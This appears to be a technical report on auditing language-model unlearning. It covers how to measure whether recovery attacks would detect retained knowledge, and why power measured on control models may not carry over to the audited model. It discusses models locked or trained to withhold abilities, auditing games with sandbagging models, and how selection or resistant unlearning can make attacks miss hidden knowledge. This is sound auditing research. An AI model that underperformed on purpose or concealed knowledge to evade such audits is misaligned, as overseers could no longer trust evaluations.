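She had decided beforehand to define the detection limit as the smallest number of records for which power is at least 80%, with 95% confidence. She had also decided to check the controls from largest to smallest and stop at the first failure, so that a smaller control passing by luck could not set the limit. The controls with 200 and 100 records pass and those with 40 do not, so her detection limit is 100 records, or half the forget set.

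The attacks tend to miss the same controls. If their misses were independent, the attacks together would have found about 66% of the controls with 40 records, but they found 57%.

Both of the missed controls with 100 records had the weights that stored the records protected and the rest changed. The procedure found 13 of the 15 such controls, which on its own supports a power of only 64%, so she also reports results separately for the two hiding methods. She checked 400 of the grader's decisions by hand and found that the grader had accepted 3 of 300 wrong answers and rejected 1 of 100 right ones, too few errors to matter with a threshold of 20.

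Her report gives the table, the full procedure and the number of controls she discarded because they hadn't learned their records. Wherever it mentions the null result, it adds this sentence:

> The attacks recovered fewer than 20 of the 200 records from the audited model. The same procedure detected retention in 28 of 30 control models that retained 100 records, so its power at that level is at least 80%, with 95% confidence. It detected retention in 17 of 30 control models that retained 40 records and gave false alarms on 2 of 60 that retained none.

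## Does power measured on controls hold for the audited model?

In the specimen audit, the attacks found retained records in 28 of 30 controls and recovered nothing from the bank's model. To treat that null result as evidence of removal, the auditor has to argue from the controls to the bank's model:

1. The attacks find the knowledge in a share *p* of the controls.
2. If the audited model retains the knowledge, it is no harder to recover there than in the controls.
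3. So if the audited model retained the knowledge, the attacks would have found it with a probability of at least *p*.

A confidence limit supports only the first premise. It accounts for the chance error from testing 30 controls instead of thousands built the same way. The second premise concerns a model outside that set, so counting successes on the controls can't establish it.

Let *r* be the probability that the second premise is true of a model that retains the knowledge. In the worst case, the attacks never work when the premise is false, so the power on the audited model is *rp*. If *p* is 95% and *r* is 70%, the power is 66.5%. Assuming no false alarms, a null result then lowers a 50% probability of retention to 25%, compared with 5% if *r* were 100%. Testing more controls of the same kind would hardly help, since even with *p* at 100% the probability of retention would fall only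 to 23%. If better-matched controls raised *r* to 90% with *p* still at 95%, it would fall to 13%.

### Why the audited model may be harder

Researchers have already broken most of the methods that produced the public models available to auditors as controls. A model that resists every known attack never qualifies as a control.

Locked models may also be too easy a test. Taylor and colleagues warn that they "may be easier to elicit" than models that withhold an ability because of goals they acquired in training. A lock, unlike unlearning, has to leave a way for the password to restore the ability, and an attack may be able to use it too. The training method also matters. In the auditing games, models that had learned to imitate a real weaker model were harder to detect than models trained from instructions to underperform.

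Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their retraining test might miss facts that unlearning had each obstructed in a different part of the network. Their frozen-layer model doesn't rule this out, because unlearning worked on the same upper layers for every birthday. An auditor could test for this weakness by storing planted facts in the lower layers, dividing them into groups, and having unlearning obstruct each group in a different upper layer. If training on some groups failed to expose the others, she would have measured the weakness.

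Newer unlearning methods are designed to withstand the attacks that auditors use. Xiao and colleagues evaluated their method, MCU, with Deeb and Roger's retraining attack. On WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.0%, a model unlearned with MLP Breaking scored 58.8% after the attack. When MCU and an earlier technique called CIR were added to MLP Breaking, the model scored 26.4% after the attack, close to guessing.

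Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, explain how unlearning can change weights that an attack's training doesn't update. When a model trains on a text, the change to each weight depends on the activation of its input. If an input is active on the forgotten material and inactive on everything else, training on other material doesn't change its weights. Their method finds weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other text and sets them to zero. An attacker who also trains on some of the forget set reactivates those inputs, which weakens the protection.

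An auditor can't spot this kind of resistance by checking that the model still learns normally. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage to existing unlearning methods. The stage reduced what relearning attacks recovered from RMU models and made those models better at learning a new task based on news articles. Low recovery might mean that the knowledge is gone or better hidden, and the auditor can't tell which from controls made with older methods.

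A developer can also produce a resistant model by selection alone. Suppose the developer makes ten versions that all retain the knowledge, runs a published attack with 90% power on each, and releases one that the attack misses. The chance of finding at least one such version is 65% if the misses are independent. An auditor who then runs the same attack will probably get a null result, although she correctly measured 90% power on her own controls. The auditor could use an attack that the developer hasn't seen, or put her controls through the same selection.

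### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978 in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. Detection power corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies. Sensitivity measured on patients with advanced, obvious disease overstates how well the test detects mild cases, which are often the ones doctors need it for. One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that at first looked very promising for diagnosing bowel cancer but later disappointed.

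In the auditing games, too, a detection rate from the trial game would have been a poor guide to the final one. The trial game used simple withholding models, and prompting and reading transcripts mostly worked, although the auditors missed one of the two models. In the final game, the opposing team tried hard to fool the auditors, who relied heavily on the same techniques in the first phase and judged four of the five models wrongly.

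In their work on benchmark contamination, Shihab and colleagues found that the size of the signal depended on the form in which a model had seen the test questions. They trained a small model on test questions in several forms and measured how far its scores on those questions shifted from its scores on unseen ones. The shift was 1.01 standard deviations when the model had seen the exact text, 0.70 for a paraphrase and 0.44 for the same words in a different order. It was about zero when the model had seen only the answer. By their formula, an audit would need about five times as many questions to detect the reordered text as the exact text (calculated here). An auditor who used only exact copies as controls would therefore overestimate her test's power to detect the other forms.

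Controls that keep either everything or nothing can cause the same bias. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether a requested deletion has happened. Suppose a user asks a developer to delete items 1 and 2, and the test responds only to the loss of item 1. The test looks perfect when the comparison models have lost items 3 and 4 and kept items 1 and 2. But it also passes a model that has lost items 1 and 3 and still holds item 2.

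For some deletions, no adjustment of the score avoids this error. If the activations after a complete deletion lie midway between those after two partial ones, any linear score for the complete deletion is the average of the scores for the partial ones, so it can't be high when both of those are low.

Average power can also hide facts that a test always misses. Luo and colleagues used 502 retrained models, so they knew exactly which items each model had never seen. Their membership attack did better than chance on average but failed to detect many individual deletions. For 7.8% of the items in one analysis, it detected the deletion only when the researchers gave it more of the model's internal activations.

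### Do recovery rates carry over between models?

Several 2026 experiments bear on the second premise, though none was designed to test it. Chen and colleagues come closest to doing so. They unlearned facts about fictitious authors from two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and ran the same relearning attacks on both. One attack trained only on data outside the forget set, and another also used some of the forget set. The table gives the rise in extraction strength, the completion measure from *OpenUnlearning*.

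| Model | Other data, 1B | Other data, 3B | Mixed data, 1B | Mixed data, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.315 | 0.376 |
| GradDiff | 0.134 | 0.184 | 0.318 | 0.358 |
| NPO | 0.089 | 0.026 | 0.205 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 0.307 | 0.068 | 0.637 | 0.700 |
| Selective pruning | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.257 |
| Never taught the facts | −0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

The models that had never learned the facts learned almost nothing from the mixed data, so the unlearned models' gains must come mostly from knowledge they had kept. The unlearned models can therefore serve as positive controls for the attack that uses only other data.

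If a rise of at least 0.1 counts as a recovery, that attack detects retained knowledge for three of the five methods at each size, so its overall power is the same on the small and larger models. But the three methods differ, because it detects RMU only in the smaller model and selective pruning only in the larger one (all calculated here). An auditor who had tested the attack on a small RMU model would have wrongly expected it to work on the larger one. With only five methods, the matching totals could also be due to chance.

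Studies across model families mostly compare how well unlearning methods resist attack. Xiao and colleagues found that adding MCU reduced recovery in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B as well as in Llama-3.1-8B. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that its method remained more resistant than others across Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. These comparisons suggest that a method's resistance carries over across families, so a resistant method could cause attacks to miss retained knowledge in all of them. They don't establish that an attack has the same detection power in each family.

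*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), a privacy paper, suggests that power measured on controls may hold for the audited model. The attacker uses "shadow" models, which stand in for the target, to develop the attack, and it stayed effective when the shadow and target models had gone through different unlearning methods. However, the attack infers what data a model was trained on and doesn't recover knowledge.

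### Reasons to trust the controls

Ordinary unlearning methods seem to change a model along a few dominant directions, and retraining soon reverses those changes. This weakness, which Xiao and colleagues set out to avoid, would explain why a single relearning attack could restore all the suppressed models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. If the audited model was unlearned with one of these methods, the second premise is fairly plausible.

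A defence can also work against only some attacks. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that is based on a theory of plain gradient descent and designed to slow relearning. When the attacker retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion with Adam, a more common training algorithm, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones. Deeb and Roger mention another defence against fine-tuning, TAR, which fails when the attacker trains only a small set of weights. An auditor who varies both the training algorithm and the weights she trains is therefore less likely to miss knowledge that a specialised defence protects.

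An auditor who reports a null result without controls still relies on the second premise, because she assumes that her attack would have worked. But she has no figure for *p* and no description of test cases to support that assumption. If she does use controls, readers who doubt that they resemble the audited model can at least point to the difference and ask her to build a control that includes it.

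### Misses count for more than successes

How closely the controls resemble the audited model matters mainly when the attack succeeds on the controls. A null result is evidence of removal only if the attack would have found the knowledge had it been there. If the attack misses knowledge that a control retains, this is a counterexample to the claim that the attack finds knowledge when it is present, however unrealistic the control is, whereas a success shows only that the claim holds for that control.

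In all eleven locked models that Le and colleagues tested, adding random noise to the weights failed to recover an ability that was certainly present. A null result from random noise is therefore worthless, whether or not locking resembles unlearning. Fine-tuning recovered the ability in all eleven, but that supports a null result from fine-tuning only if unlearned knowledge is no harder to reach than locked knowledge.

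| | Attack finds the knowledge | Attack misses the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Control is easier than the audited model** | Weak support for a null result, since the attack may still fail on the audited model | The null result is void |
| **Control is at least as hard as the audited model** | Good support for a null result | The null result has no support unless the auditor can show separately that the audited model is easier |

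With many controls, a few misses lower the measured power and don't rule out the attack altogether.

One objection is that an auditor could always build a control from which no attack would recover the knowledge, for instance by encrypting some of the weights and keeping the key. The attack's failure on that control wouldn't make it likely that the audited model held hidden knowledge. But a null result on the audited model still couldn't rule out this kind of hiding, so the auditor would need another reason to dismiss it, such as training records showing that the developer had used only ordinary unlearning.

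The second premise requires only that the controls be at least as hard to recover knowledge from as the audited model. If an auditor is unsure how well the developer's method hides knowledge, she should err on the side of harder controls. She has to judge difficulty separately for each attack, because a lock that defeats one attack may be easy for another to break.

### Matching the method, the model and the facts

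The auditor can most directly make the second premise plausible by building the controls with the developer's own unlearning method, code and settings. The auditor should also start from the same base model and unlearn similar facts, because a method's effects depend on its settings, the base model and the facts. By the sensitivity measure in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU hardly changed Qwen3-32B on WMDP but clearly changed Llama-3.1-8B, most strongly on the hazardous material. It changed Zephyr-7B at least as much on related material that the model should have kept as on the hazardous material. On a set of news articles, RMU hardly changed any of the three models tested.

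The controls can never fully match the audited model, because the auditor has to protect the weights that store the planted facts, and that restriction may make the facts easier to recover.

Shihab and colleagues require four checks on the controls in a contamination audit, and an unlearning auditor can adapt them:

- **Blind separation.** A classifier that reads only the text of the items, without access to the model, should be unable to tell seen items from unseen ones. Otherwise an attack may be responding to their subject or style. For unlearning, the items are questions about facts that the controls hold and facts that they lack.
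- **Clean-channel transport.** Unseen items should score about the same in a model that trained on some of the test as in one that didn't. The auditor can try this on the audited model itself, by inventing facts that no model has seen and comparing their scores there with their scores in the controls.
- **Channel stability.** The scores of seen and unseen items shouldn't depend on how many other items the model has seen. She can compare controls that hold a tenth of the facts with controls that hold them all.
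- **Independence unit.** Paraphrases of an item, and repeated answers to it, count as one observation.

For the middle two checks, the study plots the share of items below each score and allows a gap of up to 0.15 between the curves.

In the study's main test of its power predictions, all six combinations of model and text failed blind separation. The seen and unseen items came from different corpora, and the text-only classifier told them apart with an AUC of 0.95. The formula had predicted power well for these combinations, but the scores may have reflected differences in content rather than memory. When the researchers instead split a single corpus at random and trained on one half, the classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. An unlearning auditor would make the same mistake by comparing real questions about viruses with invented questions about birthdays.

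Shihab and colleagues say their checks can reveal large mismatches but can't prove that a match is perfect. The meaning of a null result depends mostly on whether retained facts would score the same in the audited model as in the controls. Nobody can check that, because nobody knows which facts, if any, the audited model retains.

### Leaving out one method at a time

To test whether power carries over to an unfamiliar unlearning method, an auditor can group her controls by the method that hid their knowledge, set one group aside, and measure the attack's power on the rest. She uses that figure to predict the attack's success rate on the group she set aside, then compares the prediction with the actual rate. She repeats this for every group. If the predictions are often wrong, she has no reason to expect a more accurate one for the audited model.

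Nobody seems to have done this for a recovery attack, but the results of Xiao and colleagues allow a rough version. They unlearned each of three forget sets from Llama-3.1-8B in eight ways and ran the retraining attack on all 24 models. Four of the eight ways included CIR, which removes the dominant directions from each training update. If a recovery is defined as a score after the attack above the midpoint between chance and the original model's score, the attack succeeded on all 12 models made without CIR and on only 3 of the 12 made with it (calculated here).

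An auditor who had seen only the first 12 models would have estimated the power at 100%. Even at the lower confidence limit, 78% if the models were independent, she would have expected at least nine successes among the others.

But nobody knows how much knowledge the CIR models kept. If CIR removed it, the attack correctly found nothing, and the power measured on the controls might still have held for these models. The held-out group must therefore consist of models that are known to hold the knowledge. For example, the auditor could plant facts in the lower layers and allow CIR to change only the upper ones.

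Chen and colleagues tested two measures meant to predict, without an attack, how much a relearning attack will recover. They calculated each measure's correlation with recovery across 30 unlearned models, then repeated the calculation without the models made by their own method. The first measure is how far unlearning moved the weights. Its correlation was −0.36 across all the models and −0.10 with their own excluded. The second, called FRAG, is high when unlearning changes weights that matter for the forget set and avoids weights that matter for other material. Its correlation was −0.78 across all the models and −0.74 with their own excluded.

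An auditor could also use measures like FRAG to check whether the audited model is unlike her controls. In the experiments on fictitious authors, the two Llama models averaged at most 0.007 on FRAG after gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO or RMU, and about 3 or more after Chen and colleagues' method. On WMDP cybersecurity questions, a larger Qwen model scored 0.185 after RMU and 9.2 after their method, so an auditor should compare scores only within one base model and forget set. If all her controls scored below 0.01 and the audited model, made from the same base, scored 3, the measured power wouldn't apply to it. She would need the original checkpoint to calculate the score.

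A score inside the controls' range would be less informative. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, use a similar one-sided rule for image classifiers. They compare an unlearned classifier's internal features with those of ten classifiers retrained without the forgotten class, and report a mismatch if the unlearned classifier falls clearly outside the retrained classifiers' range. For a result inside the range, they report only that they found no sign of a mismatch, and they say this doesn't certify complete forgetting.

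### Reporting the lowest power

Since the auditor doesn't know which type of control the audited model most resembles, she should report the lowest power she found for any type as well as the average. In the specimen audit, the lower limit on power at 100 records is 80% for all the controls together but 64% for the harder of the two hiding methods. A reader who suspects that the bank's model resembles the harder type should use 64%.

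For some attacks, power on the controls will be close to power on the audited model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests attacks that infer which class a classifier has unlearned. One attack, which compares the model's parameters before and after unlearning, succeeded more than 90% of the time against every unlearning method tested. Another did well against some methods and poorly against others, so its average success rate would mislead an auditor whose model was unlearned with one of the methods where the attack does poorly.

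The lowest of several power estimates tends to be too low, because some estimates fall below the true value by chance. If an attack has 90% power on each of five types of control and the auditor tests 15 controls of each type, the lowest observed power will average about 81% (calculated here). This error makes her more cautious about a null result, and she can reduce it by building more controls of each type. The lowest estimate still covers only the types she thought to build.
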